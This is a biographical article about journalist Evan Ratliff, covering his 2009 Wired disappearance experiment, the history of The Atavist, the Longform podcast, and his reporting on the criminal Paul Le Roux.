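# Evan Ratliff: from Wired journalist and Atavist co-founder to host of Shell Game

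## Magazine work and the 2009 attempt to disappear

Evan Ratliff, born around 1975, is an American magazine journalist, author and podcast host. He has written for Wired, The New Yorker and National Geographic, co-founded the digital magazine The Atavist, and wrote The Mastermind, a book about the criminal Paul Le Roux. He is also known for experimenting on himself. In 2009 he tried to live under a false name for a month while readers of Wired hunted him. In 2024 he used a synthetic copy of his voice to make his phone calls, and in 2025 he started a company whose staff were AI agents, programs that can send email and place calls as well as answer questions. He told the last two stories in his podcast, Shell Game.

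Most of this work is long-form journalism, which means reported true stories of several thousand words or more, told as narratives with scenes, characters and some suspense about the ending. Some of it is also immersive reporting, in which the reporter lives through the events being covered and becomes part of the story. The method dates back at least to the 1880s, when Nellie Bly got herself admitted to a New York asylum to write about the abuse of its patients. Critics complain that reporters who are this involved lose their distance from events. Such reporters can also change the events they cover, which is a problem for the 2009 experiment.

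### From fact checker to freelance

By his own account, Ratliff got into magazines by luck. He grew up in Atlanta, went to Duke University, took photographs for the college paper and then spent a year as a software consultant. In Literary Hub's *Evan Ratliff on Finding the Right Story*, he recalls applying for every magazine internship he could find and getting one reply, a rejection postcard from Mother Jones. When a consulting job took him to San Francisco, he called Wired, and the front desk put him through to Bill Goggins, the articles editor. Goggins took him around the bars of North Beach, with a Manhattan at each stop, and then offered him an internship. Condé Nast had just bought the magazine, and nobody had filled the post.

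This was during the dot-com boom. King (2019), who worked there with him, remembers them both as "Wired lackeys". Ratliff opened the mail, then became a fact checker, which meant phoning people a writer had interviewed and going over how the writer had used the interview. He told O'Meara, in *Evan Ratliff on Garbage-ing, Legwork in Pitching, and ‘The Mastermind’*, that the job let him study how finished stories were put together, and that seeing how bad some first drafts were gave him hope.

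While Ratliff was at Wired, somebody, probably the political writer John Heilemann, told him to read Hunter S. Thompson, who had spent a year among a motorcycle gang for Hell's Angels (1966). Ratliff admired Thompson's reporting but didn't imitate his voice. He told Literary Hub that anyone who sets out to be Hunter Thompson is making a huge mistake, but that he did want to write stories in which his own involvement changed or revealed something.

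Ratliff turned down a secure job as an editor to go freelance. In Portrait of a Creative, he says the subject that interests him most is identity, including the radical ways people try to change theirs. His early freelance work covered a wider range of subjects. In 2001 he talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent voice on the dangers of AI. In 2005 he published Safe, written with Martha Baer, Katrina Heron and Oliver Morton, which Penguin Random House's *Evan Ratliff* describes as a book about innovation and counterterrorism. The same year The New Yorker ran "The Zombie Hunters", his article on a company that defended websites against extortionists. The extortionists controlled "zombie" networks, large numbers of hijacked computers that can knock a site offline. Masnick (2005), who runs the technology blog Techdirt, was struck by how much the hunters in the article resembled the people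 they hunted.

### A question and a set of rules

Ratliff and his editor at Wired, Nicholas Thompson, had traded ideas for stories about disappearances for years. *'Missing' Wired Magazine Writer Tracked Down* (Heussner, 2009) reports that in January 2009 Ratliff proposed going underground himself for a month and writing about it. Thompson at first called the idea "sort of crazy", and the two spent about another month working out how to do it. They wanted to know whether digital technology makes it harder or easier to escape a past life.

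Ratliff first published a conventional article, "Gone Forever: What Does It Take to Really Disappear?", in Wired's September 2009 issue. It was about Matthew Alan Sheppard, a 42-year-old from Searcy, Arkansas. The Associated Press outlined the case in *Man Resurfaces Six Months After Alleged Embezzlement, Fake Drowning*. One February Sheppard's wife reported that he had fallen into the Little Red River while reaching for his dog's collar, and rescuers searched for two days. His employer had been asking about his expense reports, and the authorities suspected him of stealing $40,000. US marshals eventually arrested him in Yankton, South Dakota.

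CBS News' *A Disappearing Act* presents the experiment as a sequel to Ratliff's story about a faked death, which he felt lacked any sense of what disappearing was like. Madisonian's *How To Lose Yourself (Or Not) in 30 Days* (2009) reprints a passage in which he gives much the same reason, writing that to understand it he "had to try it myself". If the January date is right, though, the plan was already months old when the Sheppard article was published, so the two probably developed together.

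The contest, which Wired called Vanish, was to run from 15 August to 15 September. Thompson explained the rules in KSL's *A soccer fan could lead you to $5,000*, a local news story published during the hunt. Ratliff had to go to the kind of city he would like to live in, do the sort of things he liked, and stay online, so he could not hide in a cabin in the woods. Before leaving, he gave Thompson the passwords to his email and bank accounts, and Thompson, acting as a private detective, publicly posted what he found there. To claim the $5,000 reward, a hunter had to photograph Ratliff, say "fluke" to him, and send Thompson the code word Ratliff gave in return. Fluke was the name of Sheppard's Labrador, as the New Orleans columnist Rose (2009) explained in *No place to hide?*

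Accounts of the money disagree less than they seem to. The NPR report *Tracking A 'Missing' Man By Virtual Bread Crumbs*, carried by KPBS, says that Wired promised Ratliff $3,000 if he stayed free and, separately, $5,000 to anyone who found him. In On the Media's *Captured*, a radio interview from the week of the capture, the host says that $3,000 of the $5,000 came out of Ratliff's own pocket, and Ratliff does not dispute this. Techdirt's *Journalism By Game* (2009) probably connects the two accounts, as it tentatively describes the $3,000 as Ratliff's fee for the article. If so, both accounts refer to the same $3,000. Ratliff would keep it if he lasted the month and forfeit it to the finder if he did not, and Wired would pay the other $2,000.

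Rose gives yet another version, in which Ratliff would collect the full $5,000 if he wasn't caught. That may not be a mistake. Thompson (2009) wrote in *Wired Tests Writer With a Series of Bold Challenges* that, with a week to go, Ratliff could now earn $400 for each of five daily challenges on top of his $3,000. The challenges would add $2,000, bringing the total to $5,000.

### Life as James Gatz

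Ratliff prepared for months. In the extract from his Wired story that appears in Knight Foundation's *How he got found*, he describes growing out his hair and beard, getting a motorcycle licence and hoarding cash in a hollowed-out book. He learned to shop online with gift cards bought with cash, which left nothing to trace. He told nobody his route or new name, so that if he got caught it would be through his own mistakes.

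Ratliff took the name James Donald Gatz. James Gatz was Jay Gatsby's name before he reinvented himself in F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel, and a Google search for it would return pages about the book. Donald is Ratliff's middle name, which he found easier to answer to. He opened email, Facebook and Twitter accounts as Gatz. He kept the Twitter account private and used it to record where he was and what he was eating, planning to reveal at the end that he had been posting his location all along. He used Tor for much of his browsing, which is software that hides a computer's internet address and therefore the user's rough location.

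Ratliff's own account, which opens Wired's *Vanishing in the Digital Age* (2009) series, begins on the evening of 13 August as he drives east out of San Francisco, watching the mirror. He had meant to travel by train but found Amtrak too strict about identification, so he took buses. He went to Las Vegas and Venice Beach, rode to St. Louis with the Hermit Thrushes, a touring band he had met through a ride-sharing site, and rented an apartment in New Orleans. In Las Vegas he dyed his hair, slicked it back and shaved down to a goatee. Later, for what he called his "disguise masterpiece", he shaved only the top of his head, rubbed tanning cream on the pale skin and kept a moustache.

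The disguise worked at least once. Thompson had told hunters about Ratliff's obsession with soccer and about a plane ticket with a layover in Salt Lake City, where the United States was playing El Salvador in a World Cup qualifier. People went to the stadium to look for him, but he sat in the crowd with his head shaved and nobody recognised him.

### The hunters, and the chain to New Orleans

Thousands of people took part, pooling their findings on Twitter under the tag #vanish and in a Facebook group. Gizmodo's *How Do You Hide From the Internet?* lists phone records, credit card statements, internet addresses and interviews with friends among the material that circulated. Sarah Manello of Rochester, New York, made more than 1,000 phone calls, and a 16-year-old in Oregon set up a secret chat room.

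Jeff Reifman, a former Microsoft manager in Seattle, read about the hunt on 24 August. He had been using grant money to build Facebook applications for studying how young people engage with the news. On 27 August he adapted that software into Vanish Team, an application where hunters could swap information about Ratliff. Rose credits it with remarkable abilities, including seeing which seats Ratliff had booked on his flights, but hunters might have learned such details from Thompson, who was reading Ratliff's accounts and publishing the contents.

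The application did matter, because Ratliff joined it. He wanted to watch his pursuers, so he signed up as Gatz, with a photograph.

Ratliff's account in On the Media and Reifman's in KPBS together give the clearest picture of what happened next. A street interviewer in Venice Beach had filmed Ratliff talking about swine flu in his early disguise of longish hair, a goatee and round glasses. After shaving his head, Ratliff leaked the video himself, hoping people would search for someone with his old appearance. Reifman watched it and thought the face looked familiar. It matched the picture of a Vanish Team member named James Donald Gatz. The name was another clue, since Ratliff had said on his own Facebook page that he was a fan of Fitzgerald's The Great Gatsby.

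Starting from the fake accounts, Reifman then approached people who could see Gatz's closed Twitter feed. He also checked the visitor logs for his own site and found that Ratliff had visited without masking his IP address, partly because Ratliff did not believe Reifman could locate him that easily. The address led to New Orleans. Gatz's Twitter account also followed Naked Pizza, a New Orleans business that sold a gluten-free crust, and Wired had already reported that Ratliff had celiac disease and could not eat wheat.

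Reifman emailed the owner, Jeff Leach, who at first took the message for a scam. Once persuaded, Leach gave his staff photographs of Ratliff and had them flag every gluten-free order. Ratliff never came in. But one of Wired's late challenges, which the hunters could also see, required him to attend a book reading. Leach saw in the newspaper that the novelist Tom Piazza was reading at Garden District Books at seven that evening, so he went and waited outside. When a man rode up on a bicycle and made eye contact, Leach asked him whether he knew anybody named Fluke. Ratliff froze, then said he was the one.

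Ratliff was caught at a bookshop. He said within days that the Naked Pizza people had found him at a book reading, and Leach's account agrees. Several news reports, including Heussner and MPR News' *Hiding your online tracks* (2010), a live blog of a radio interview, say instead that he was caught in or on the way to a pizzeria.

Ratliff was caught on Tuesday 8 September. Rose puts the capture on the 10th, which can't be right, because Rose also calls it the 25th day of the contest and the 10th would have been the 27th, and because Techdirt was already writing about the capture on the 9th. Sources also count the days differently. On the Media says 24, the time elapsed since 15 August. Rose and MPR News say 25, which counts both the first and last days. Gizmodo's 27 fits if the count starts on the evening Ratliff drove out of San Francisco.

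### What the capture says about privacy

Ratliff talked afterwards more about his state of mind than about technology. He became paranoid about two days in and stayed that way, fearing that anyone who glanced at him might be about to say the code word. His only relief was checking what the hunters knew, which he did obsessively, even after he heard Thompson say on the radio that they hoped to catch him that way. He told Rose that the strain of vanishing soon forces a person into "a lapse of discipline that will get you caught". At times he also felt free of obligations to anyone, but he told KPBS that the adventures were worth very little because he couldn't share them with friends and family.

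Ratliff's account is good evidence of what hiding feels like, because he hid with money at stake and thousands of strangers looking for him. It is weaker evidence about whether a person can disappear, and the press tended to confuse the two questions. MPR News, for example, concluded that "you can run, but you can't hide".

Ratliff himself supplied some of the clues that led the hunters to him, including the video, the Gatz photograph and the unmasked address. Wired supplied the others, by publishing the profile that mentioned his celiac disease and setting the challenge that sent him to the book reading. Without that challenge, Leach had only pizza orders to watch, and Ratliff had not turned up as a customer. Ratliff told CBS News that the daily tasks "helped expose me a little more", which seems an understatement. The hunters knew the city and still had a week left, so they might well have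 found him anyway, but nobody can say.

The organisers influenced the earlier stages too. Thompson and Mike Selinker of Lone Shark Games, who helped design the challenges, worked out from the toll tag on Ratliff's car that he would probably abandon it. They fed hunters part of the licence plate through an invented friend, and Selinker then planted a confirming message on a website about licence plates. They published the late challenges as strings of numbers that readers could decode only by solving that week's New York Times crosswords. This is excellent game design, but it has obvious problems as a test of privacy, partly because a real pursuer does not usually start with the fugitive's bank password.

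The rules forbade the best defence, which Ratliff said in On the Media is to stay offline and drop everything, including using new accounts to look back at the old life. His own month supports this. Rose reports that his phone, computer and bank cards twice showed no activity, and both times his pursuers lost him completely. Few runaways have thousands of volunteers looking for them, although Ratliff told MPR News that insurance companies will wait years for someone to resurface.

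Reifman matched a face, a favourite novel and a diet across accounts that Ratliff had meant to keep apart, without breaking Tor or any other tool. Ratliff's new name did little to hide his old habits, and one unprotected visit to a website was enough to locate him. Before leaving, Ratliff had tried to gauge how much strangers could learn about him, and he told CBS News that they pieced together everything connected to him online.

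Wired made his account a cover story that December and later, according to Penguin Random House, picked it as one of the twenty best in the magazine's history. For Ratliff it was the biggest thing he had done, and the attention it drew made him think about where else long narrative stories, which he had found hard to place, might run. He told Literary Hub that The New Yorker would print 10,000 words but had David Grann and Susan Orlean on staff to write them, and that a digital publication would have no such limits on space.

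## The Atavist and the Longform podcast, 2009 to 2024

In *Multimedia storytelling at The Atavist*, an early 2012 interview with Nieman Storyboard, Ratliff says he entered journalism believing that everybody eventually got to write 10,000-word stories, but found that stories now ran to 3,500 words. He could think of about five magazines that would consider a longer one, and said that hundreds of people pitched to The New Yorker alone every day.

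Many good stories are much too short to fill a 200-page book. Websites had room for them but little money for reporting. Ratliff told Lauren Kirchner of the Columbia Journalism Review that long journalism is the most expensive kind to produce and short opinion pieces are the cheapest.

In autumn 2009 Ratliff and Nicholas Thompson, his editor on Vanish, started meeting in bars with Jefferson Rabb, a programmer and designer who had built the website for Thompson's book. At first they considered starting a magazine. Ratliff told Nieman Storyboard shortly after the launch that they then settled on stories longer than a magazine article and shorter than a book, a length that made no economic sense in print. Such stories might be viable on screens. The Kindle and the iPhone already existed, and Ratliff, who had just moved to New York, was reading on his phone on the subway.

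They called their venture The Atavist, after the biological term for an evolutionary throwback. Ratliff told Langer, in *How to apply best-of-breed storytelling principles in a digital world*, that the name referred to bringing old habits, such as strong plots and thorough fact-checking, to digital publishing.

The partners had the idea in 2009 but published nothing until January 2011, and some accounts confuse the two dates. American Journalism Review's *‘Lots of Ways to Tell a Story’* (2013) puts the iPad app's launch in 2009, which is impossible because Apple had not yet released the iPad. Gust's *Atavist*, a company profile for investors, gives a third date, July 2010, which is probably when the partners formally founded the business.

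### Stories with a soundtrack

Rabb spent much of the year before the launch building a prototype. The others kept thinking of things a story might include, and he eventually proposed building a system that would make them all easy to add. This became a content management system, the software a publisher uses to write, lay out and release its material. Ratliff used it to design the stories himself.

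The Atavist launched with two stories. Ratliff wrote "Lifted", about thieves in Sweden who stole a helicopter and smashed through the skylight of a depot holding $150 million in cash. Prosecutors gave him a DVD of the surveillance footage, which he cut into a short film that readers of the app saw before chapter one. Brendan Koerner wrote "Piano Demon", about Teddy Weatherford, a once-famous American jazz pianist who went to China and died in India. Koerner had tracked down Weatherford's recordings, and he and Ratliff spent days arguing over which 15-second clip belonged beside which passage.

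Every story came with an audiobook, usually read by its author, and the app kept readers' place when they switched between listening and reading. Readers could tap to see maps, timelines, character profiles and footnotes. They could also turn all of this off, and Ratliff told Kirchner that the off switch was the most important button in the app. Later stories added other features. Cris Beam's memoir of her mother let readers turn the pages of a diary she had kept at age seven, and Matthew Power's story from Papua New Guinea opened with a loop of jungle sounds.

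The multimedia may not have mattered much to readers. Most bought the Kindle edition, which was plain text. Early Kindle editions had included photographs, until the founders discovered that Amazon was charging them for large files. The app recorded what its users tapped on, but a year after the launch nobody at the company had looked at the data. Ratliff thought people liked the length, but said the appeal of the multimedia was "still unclear".

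### What a story cost and what its writer earned

A story cost $2.99 in the app and $1.99 on the Kindle or the Nook, Barnes & Noble's e-reader. The founders set these prices by comparing a story's length with a book's. Apple, Amazon and other retailers usually kept 30%, and The Atavist split the remainder equally with the writer, leaving the writer about 70 cents from each $1.99 sale.

The writer also received a fee. Book authors normally earn no royalties until sales have paid back the advance, and Ratliff told Kirchner that he had never earned anything beyond his own. He therefore arranged for The Atavist's writers to earn royalties from the first copy sold. The Atavist sold stories singly partly because bundling them would have made it hard to work out what each writer was owed.

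Ratliff estimated that the writer of a story that flopped would earn about what Harper's paid, and gave a dollar a word as the standard rate. A success could bring in several times more. The science writer David Dobbs had pitched Wired an article about people who search for the remains of Second World War soldiers, mentioning in passing that his mother had had a wartime affair with a man who disappeared. Wired turned it down. Ratliff asked for his mother's story instead, and estimated that Dobbs had already made four times what Wired would have paid him. Writers also got half of any film or television money, though some disliked having to share it.

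These figures come from Ratliff, who as a founder naturally talked about the stories that had done well. He did warn that the arrangement was no "panacea" and that his writers also had book contracts or magazine work. He had started The Atavist partly because he was tired of hearing no from magazines, but its editors usually took only two of the 40 or 50 pitches that reached each monthly meeting.

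### The software pays the bills

The Atavist sold more than 100,000 copies in its first year, but most of its income came from licensing Rabb's software, which other publishers had asked to use. By early 2012, licence fees were bringing in five or six times as much as the stories. Ratliff called licensing "our version of advertising". Columbia University's journalism school and the textbook publisher Pearson paid for the software, as did the conference organiser TED, which was planning a line of short books.

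The figures are roughly consistent. At $1.99 each, 100,000 copies would leave the company about $70,000 after the retailers' and writers' shares. Licence income of five or six times that would bring the total to between $420,000 and $490,000, close to the $500,000 in annual revenue on the Gust profile. This was enough for a handful of employees, and the profile describes the company as profitable.

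The founders started with their own money, partly because a venture capitalist who saw the software at a meeting had asked why they were wasting their time on content. In 2012 they took outside investment. Adweek's *The Atavist Lands $1.5 Million in Funding* quotes a New York Times report that they had raised the first $1 million of a planned $1.5 million. The backers included Google's Eric Schmidt, Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen, and Founders Fund, an investment firm whose leaders included Peter Thiel.

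Ratliff was by then both chief executive and editor. He told Lynn Rosen of Book Business that the firm was "a media and a software company", but the balance between the two was shifting. Nieman Lab's *Atavist begins offering in-app subscriptions to its stories* (2012) notes that the company had dropped "The" from its name, while the publication remained The Atavist. The Atavist had published 18 stories by that November, when it began selling three-month subscriptions for $6.99. To address the old objection to bundles, it divided the subscription money among writers by downloads.

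The software went on sale to the public as Creatavist. At the end of 2013, anyone could publish one story with it for free. Unlimited stories cost $10 a month, and a plan that included the user's own app and web store cost $250 a month. The Boston radio station WBUR used Creatavist to cover the trial of the gangster Whitey Bulger.

Ratliff had described the risks of growing in a talk in September 2012. According to notes on the talk in *XOXO* (Dash, 2012), he said that founders are tempted to keep a project small and informal so that they won't have to fire anyone if it fails. He thought they should be brave enough to build a real company anyway.

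### Layoffs, sale and afterlife

Atavist Books, a separate venture backed by Barry Diller's internet company IAC, was the first to close, at the end of 2014. It had published a handful of titles, including Karen Russell's novella *Sleep Donation*. The software seemed to be doing better. Digiday's *How Atavist is winning over publishers*, from October 2015, reports that Mental Floss, Esquire and Vice had all used it, and that California Sunday, a new magazine, ran its website on it. Small publishers liked being able to produce elaborate pages without hiring programmers. Atavist had also dropped its app, because web browsers could now do nearly everything the app did.

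Two months later the company cut half its staff, Owen (2015) reported on 16 December in *Atavist cuts half its staff and searches for a sustainable path*. Publishers Lunch, a trade newsletter, says that seven people were laid off, and that Atavist had raised another $2 million a little over a year earlier but then failed to find more. Five people remained. The e-book blog TeleRead, summarising Owen's report, says that 65,000 people used the software, of whom only about 400 paid.

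Ratliff saw "a clear path to profitability" because the number of users had grown by more than 15% in each of the previous three months. But only one in 160 existing users paid, and if new users paid at the same rate, the growth would not have brought in much money.

Former employees complained of a lack of direction and thought the company had given up its app a year or so too late. They may have been bitter, and some of the trouble came from outside the company. The partnership with Pearson ended after a change of executives there, IAC cut back on e-books, and investors lost interest in start-ups devoted to reading and writing. Medium, a simpler publishing service, was also attracting many of the writers Atavist might have won. TeleRead raised a more basic objection, that plenty of newspapers and magazines were publishing long stories online without Atavist's help.

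Ratliff was still chief executive at the time of the layoffs. By June 2018 Rabb was chief executive and Seyward Darby, formerly of Foreign Policy, was editing the magazine, so Ratliff stepped back sometime in the two and a half years between. His serial The Mastermind ran in the magazine in 2016, but he had been writing for The Atavist since its first day, so the serial does little to show when he stepped back.

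On 21 June 2018 Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, announced that it had bought the magazine and the software for an undisclosed sum (Automattic, 2018). By then the magazine had received two Emmy nominations and nine National Magazine Award nominations, with one win. The win was for feature writing, according to Poynter's *The Atavist Magazine finds a home in the WordPress universe* (2018). The first National Magazine Award nomination had come by early 2012, for David Wolman's story about activists in the Egyptian revolution, and some people had objected that a publisher of single stories was not a magazine.

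Matt Mullenweg, Automattic's chief executive, planned to keep the magazine going and to move the software's best features, and then its customers, to WordPress.com. Automattic retired the Atavist platform three years later. The magazine moved in April 2021 to Newspack, Automattic's system for news publishers. Rabb had also led Newspack's development, and he wrote the tool that transferred the old stories.

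The magazine still publishes one story a month and has outlasted the software that paid for its journalism in 2012. Darby told Newspack (2021) that it still gave writers half of its subscription income, and that Automattic, its parent company, added two dollars for every dollar the subscriptions earned. Most of the subscription-linked money for new stories therefore comes from Automattic. The Atavist found a lasting way to publish stories of this length, but there is little evidence that readers alone will pay for them.

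In a later Wired article about his second start-up, HurumoAI, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, Ratliff writes that he "wasn't born to be a startup manager" and that the technology side of Atavist "kind of fizzled out". His account agrees with what his former employees said, but it leaves out the seven years in which the company kept going and won its awards.

### Longform

While running Atavist, Ratliff became a podcast host in 2012, when he started the Longform podcast with Max Linsky and Aaron Lammer in a makeshift studio at The Atavist's offices. Linsky and Lammer had founded the website Longform in Brooklyn in April 2010 to recommend good long articles from around the internet. Soon after The Atavist launched, Ratliff cited Longform's loyal following as a sign that people still read long articles.

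The podcast's format hardly changed in twelve years. Each week one of the hosts interviewed one guest, nearly always a journalist or an author, about how they worked. Some conversations covered a whole career and others a single story. Early guests included David Grann of The New Yorker, and later ones included Renata Adler, Seymour Hersh and Hillary Clinton. Several of The Atavist's writers also appeared, including Koerner and Power. Ratliff himself was a guest in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022.

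Ratliff was also the founding story editor of Pop-Up Magazine, a live show in which journalists performed their stories on stage, according to The Atavist Magazine's *About* page. Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO* instead calls him a co-founder.

Longform gave Ratliff long practice at interviewing for audio, but it was a conversation programme, without the scenes and suspense of his magazine work. He was paying attention to people who used those techniques in podcasts. In his interview with Langer, around the time of the layoffs, he named Serial, whose first season re-examined a single murder case, and said he was astounded by how inventive such work was.

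The podcast joined Vox Media's network in August 2021, and the website stopped recommending articles the following January. Linsky, Lammer and Ratliff ended the podcast in June 2024, after 585 episodes. The New York Times wrote that it had by then become required listening for new writers.

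## Reporting on Paul Le Roux and on impostors, 2016 to 2022

In September 2013 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) caught Joseph Hunter, a former American soldier nicknamed Rambo, plotting to kill one of its agents for money. Ratliff told Literary Hub that he did a little reporting on the arrest but held back because it was the kind of story magazine editors want, and he assumed somebody else would write it. Nobody did. More arrests followed, for smuggling North Korean methamphetamine, and they were somehow related to Hunter's. In December 2014 the New York Times identified the man who connected the cases as Paul Calder Le Roux, a programmer born in Zimbabwe who had been secretly in American custody for two years.

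Ratliff wrote about Le Roux in The Mastermind, a seven-part serial that ran in The Atavist Magazine in March and April 2016, and then in a book with the same title, which Random House published in January 2019. The South African news site IOL described him as The Atavist's chief executive while the serial was running, so he was writing it for a company he still ran.

### Two men with one name

Ratliff compares his early research to a brute-force attack, in which a codebreaker tries every possible password. He took the court filings on Hunter and on Le Roux's pharmacy business, RX Limited, listed every person, company and place in them, and searched for them individually and in combination. After months he had tens of thousands of pages and little idea of what Le Roux was like.

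Ratliff had also found a second Paul Le Roux, known to privacy enthusiasts around 2000 for encryption software called E4M, who had disappeared from the internet in 2004. He recounts in *The Mastermind Episode 3* how he connected the two. An email address in E4M's documentation also appeared on old message boards, and E4M's website was registered to an Australian company whose filings gave its owner's full name and date of birth. In October 2015, Ratliff found a website that the E4M Le Roux had once owned and later transferred to a Philippine company controlled by the crime boss. Jeff Reifman had traced Ratliff in much the same way in 2009.

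Ratliff's best source emailed him on 10 March 2016, the day the serial was due to begin. The sender used the name Lulu and turned out to be a relative of Le Roux's. Lulu sent him Le Roux's birth certificate and a copy of a passport, and the two were soon chatting online every few days. The third episode relies heavily on what Lulu told him, so Ratliff was still reporting the serial after publication had started.

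Ratliff checked much of this with former law-enforcement officials, but says that in a few instances he had only Lulu's word. Lulu remembers $100 million in cash, in wicker baskets along the wall of Le Roux's Manila office. That sum would weigh about a tonne in $100 bills, and the figure is presumably Lulu's estimate.

Other people were harder to find. Ratliff met a former associate outside a Starbucks in Manila and a former call-centre employee in a Tel Aviv shopping mall. He also read a murder file at a police station in Taytay, outside Manila. Most of Le Roux's former employees would talk only anonymously, because they expected him to get out of prison one day and to have money hidden somewhere.

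### From free software to RX Limited

Le Roux was born in 1972 in Bulawayo, then in Rhodesia, and grew up with an adoptive family there and in South Africa. He left school at 16 and taught himself most of what he knew about programming. In 1997, in Australia, he began writing E4M, short for Encryption for the Masses, which could encrypt a whole hard drive and hide the existence of encrypted files. He gave it away, with a manifesto about governments' growing powers over private life, and was soon short of money.

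Wilfried Hafner, an Italian telecommunications engineer, then hired Le Roux to build the core of a commercial encryption product. Hafner ended the contract when he discovered that Le Roux had put some of the paid work into E4M, where anybody could copy it. In 2004 anonymous developers used E4M's code as the basis of TrueCrypt, a free program that became one of the most popular of its kind. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that the US National Security Agency had failed to break it. Le Roux has admitted writing E4M but denies writing TrueCrypt.

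By then Le Roux had found a better business, selling drugs, mostly painkillers, online through RX Limited. Customers ordered on one of thousands of websites and filled in a questionnaire. Le Roux's software sent the questionnaire to an American doctor, who approved the order without meeting the patient, and then to a pharmacist, who posted the pills. DEA agents placed test orders that listed addiction, withdrawal and haemorrhoids as their complaints, and the doctors approved every one, according to FOX 9's *Prosecution describes online operation in federal drug trafficking case*.

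The official figures support Ratliff's estimate that RX Limited earned hundreds of millions of dollars. Prosecutors put its sales at more than $200 million, according to the Star Tribune's *Surprise acquittal for two defendants in international drug trial in St. Paul* (2017). Lulu remembered Le Roux mentioning four or five million a month, which would add up to $200 million in about four years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Doctor Who Conspired with Internet Pharmacy Organization to Unlawfully Sell Prescription Drugs* describes a Virginia doctor who approved more than 158,000 orders between October 2007 and September 2010, or nearly 150 a day. Prosecutors said doctors received $2 an order, so he would have made a little over $300,000.

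Le Roux put the profits into cocaine, gold, timber and weapons. A report to the UN Security Council accused his company Southern Ace of "egregious violations" of the arms embargo on Somalia. He also hired former soldiers, including Hunter, as enforcers, and had people killed when he thought they had stolen from him.

Ratliff told The Hindu that Le Roux was "fully a product of the Internet age" and that his early life was close to a Silicon Valley cliché. The comparison fits RX Limited, which depended on clever software, better than it fits Le Roux's later crimes. He smuggled gold and paid for murders, which criminals did long before the internet, and his programming helped him little with either.

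### Seven murders and 25 years

In September 2012 DEA agents lured Le Roux to Liberia with a fake deal to supply a Colombian cartel with what it needed to make methamphetamine. Liberian police arrested him, turned down his bribe and handed him to the Americans. He agreed to cooperate on the flight to New York. On arrival he signed an agreement that barred prosecutors from charging him with any further crimes he confessed to, and he later admitted a part in seven murders.

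For the next two years, Le Roux helped the DEA trap his own employees, who thought he was still free. In *The Mastermind Episode 7*, Ratliff counts at least 12 resulting arrests and questions their value. Lawyers call using a boss to catch his subordinates "cooperating down", since investigators usually use small criminals to catch bigger ones. The DEA invented the drug shipments and murder targets in the main stings.

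One of those arrested was Moran Oz, who had run Le Roux's call centre in Israel. Oz said Le Roux's men had once thrown him off a boat and shot at him. He was still trying to get severance pay for his former staff when Le Roux, prompted by the DEA, invited him to Romania to settle it. Oz's lawyers forced the government to produce Le Roux at a hearing in St. Paul, Minnesota, on 1 March 2016, and Ratliff went to watch.

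It was Le Roux's first public appearance since his arrest. When asked his profession, he said he had "worked as a programmer for many years". Oz's lawyer asked whether he had ordered the murder of a customs agent, and Le Roux corrected him, saying the victim had been an estate agent. He then agreed that he had ordered the murder of a second estate agent.

A year later the judge acquitted Oz, citing "a dearth of evidence", after 18 days of trial and before the defence had called a witness. The acquittal supports Ratliff's doubts about the stings, at least in Oz's case.

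Hunter got 20 years for the invented plot against the DEA agent, and then prosecutors tried him for the murder of Catherine Lee, an estate agent in the Philippines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Mercenary Sentenced To Life In Prison* states that two men from North Carolina, Adam Samia and Carl David Stillwell, shot her on 12 February 2012 and that Hunter paid them $35,000 each. Ratliff (2023) dates the murder to 2011 in an update to *The Mastermind*, but his 2016 reports give the correct year. All three men received life sentences. In June 2023, the Supreme Court rejected Samia's complaint about how prosecutors had used Stillwell's confession.

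Prosecutors never charged Le Roux with Lee's murder, although he had ordered and paid for it. In June 2020 a judge in New York sentenced him to 25 years for other crimes, including drug offences and selling weapons technology to Iran. Ratliff had warned in 2016 that Le Roux might serve less time for seven murders than some of his employees would for two that never happened. He got five years more than those employees, but far less than the men who killed Lee for him. He could also face extradition to the Philippines, where CoinDesk reported he was wanted on a separate murder charge.

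### The book and its rival

Ratliff told Literary Hub that he had realised, while the serial was still coming out, how much of the story he did not understand. The reviewer for Splice Today pointed out that publishing it helped, because people who knew more got in touch. Lulu and the associate from the Manila Starbucks agreed to appear in the book under their real names. That matters more than most of the new details, because readers can judge a named relative's account in a way they cannot judge a pseudonymous one.

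Elaine Shannon, who had long covered the DEA, published a competing book, Hunting LeRoux, the same year. Its subtitle calls it "the inside story of the DEA takedown", and Shannon tells much of it from the side of the agents who planned the Liberian sting. She had good access to them, and *The unbelievable story of Paul le Roux* (Wilhelm, 2020) credits her for a still from the DEA's undercover video. Ratliff spent more time with Le Roux's employees and their lawyers, and he paid more attention to the slower investigation of RX Limited that Kim Brill, a DEA investigator, ran from Minnesota. This probably explains why he was readier to ask whether the government had made a good bargain.

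In South Africa, Daily Maverick's *A Mastermind Unmasked* gave the book most of the credit for clarifying the extent of Le Roux's crimes. The Splice Today reviewer wondered why anybody would want to write a book with so many dangerous people in it, and considered Ratliff's own explanations, including his background in technology and his interest in the dark side of the world.

A former Le Roux employee in Tel Aviv told Ratliff that Le Roux had wanted to be the biggest criminal ever caught, and that publishing the story would give him what he wanted. Ratliff ended the serial with that remark and did not answer it.

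### Was Le Roux the inventor of Bitcoin?

After Ratliff's book came out, some readers began to suspect that Le Roux was Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonym of the unknown person or group who published the design for Bitcoin in 2008 and fell silent in 2011. They had noticed that a passport published by Ratliff gave Le Roux's full name as Paul Solotshi Calder Le Roux.

Other details besides the name supported the theory. Le Roux was a gifted programmer who understood encryption, had already given away one important program, and distrusted governments and banks. In the 1990s he posted a long list of Australia's faults on a message board, including that "banks report on everything you do". By 2008 he had a great deal of money to move across borders and was used to working under false names. He had written software for an online casino, and the early Bitcoin code contained parts of an unfinished poker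 program. His arrest would also explain why nobody has spent the roughly one million bitcoins thought to belong to Satoshi.

In July 2019, Ratliff reviewed the evidence that Le Roux created Bitcoin in a Wired article headlined "Was Bitcoin Created by This International Drug Dealer? Maybe!" He concluded that the evidence lacked a "single fact that couldn't be explained away by coincidence". He also admitted fitting it into a narrative, according to NewsBTC's *Reports That Bitcoin Creator is an International Drug and Arms Dealer Resurface*, and conceded that Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, was probably someone else.

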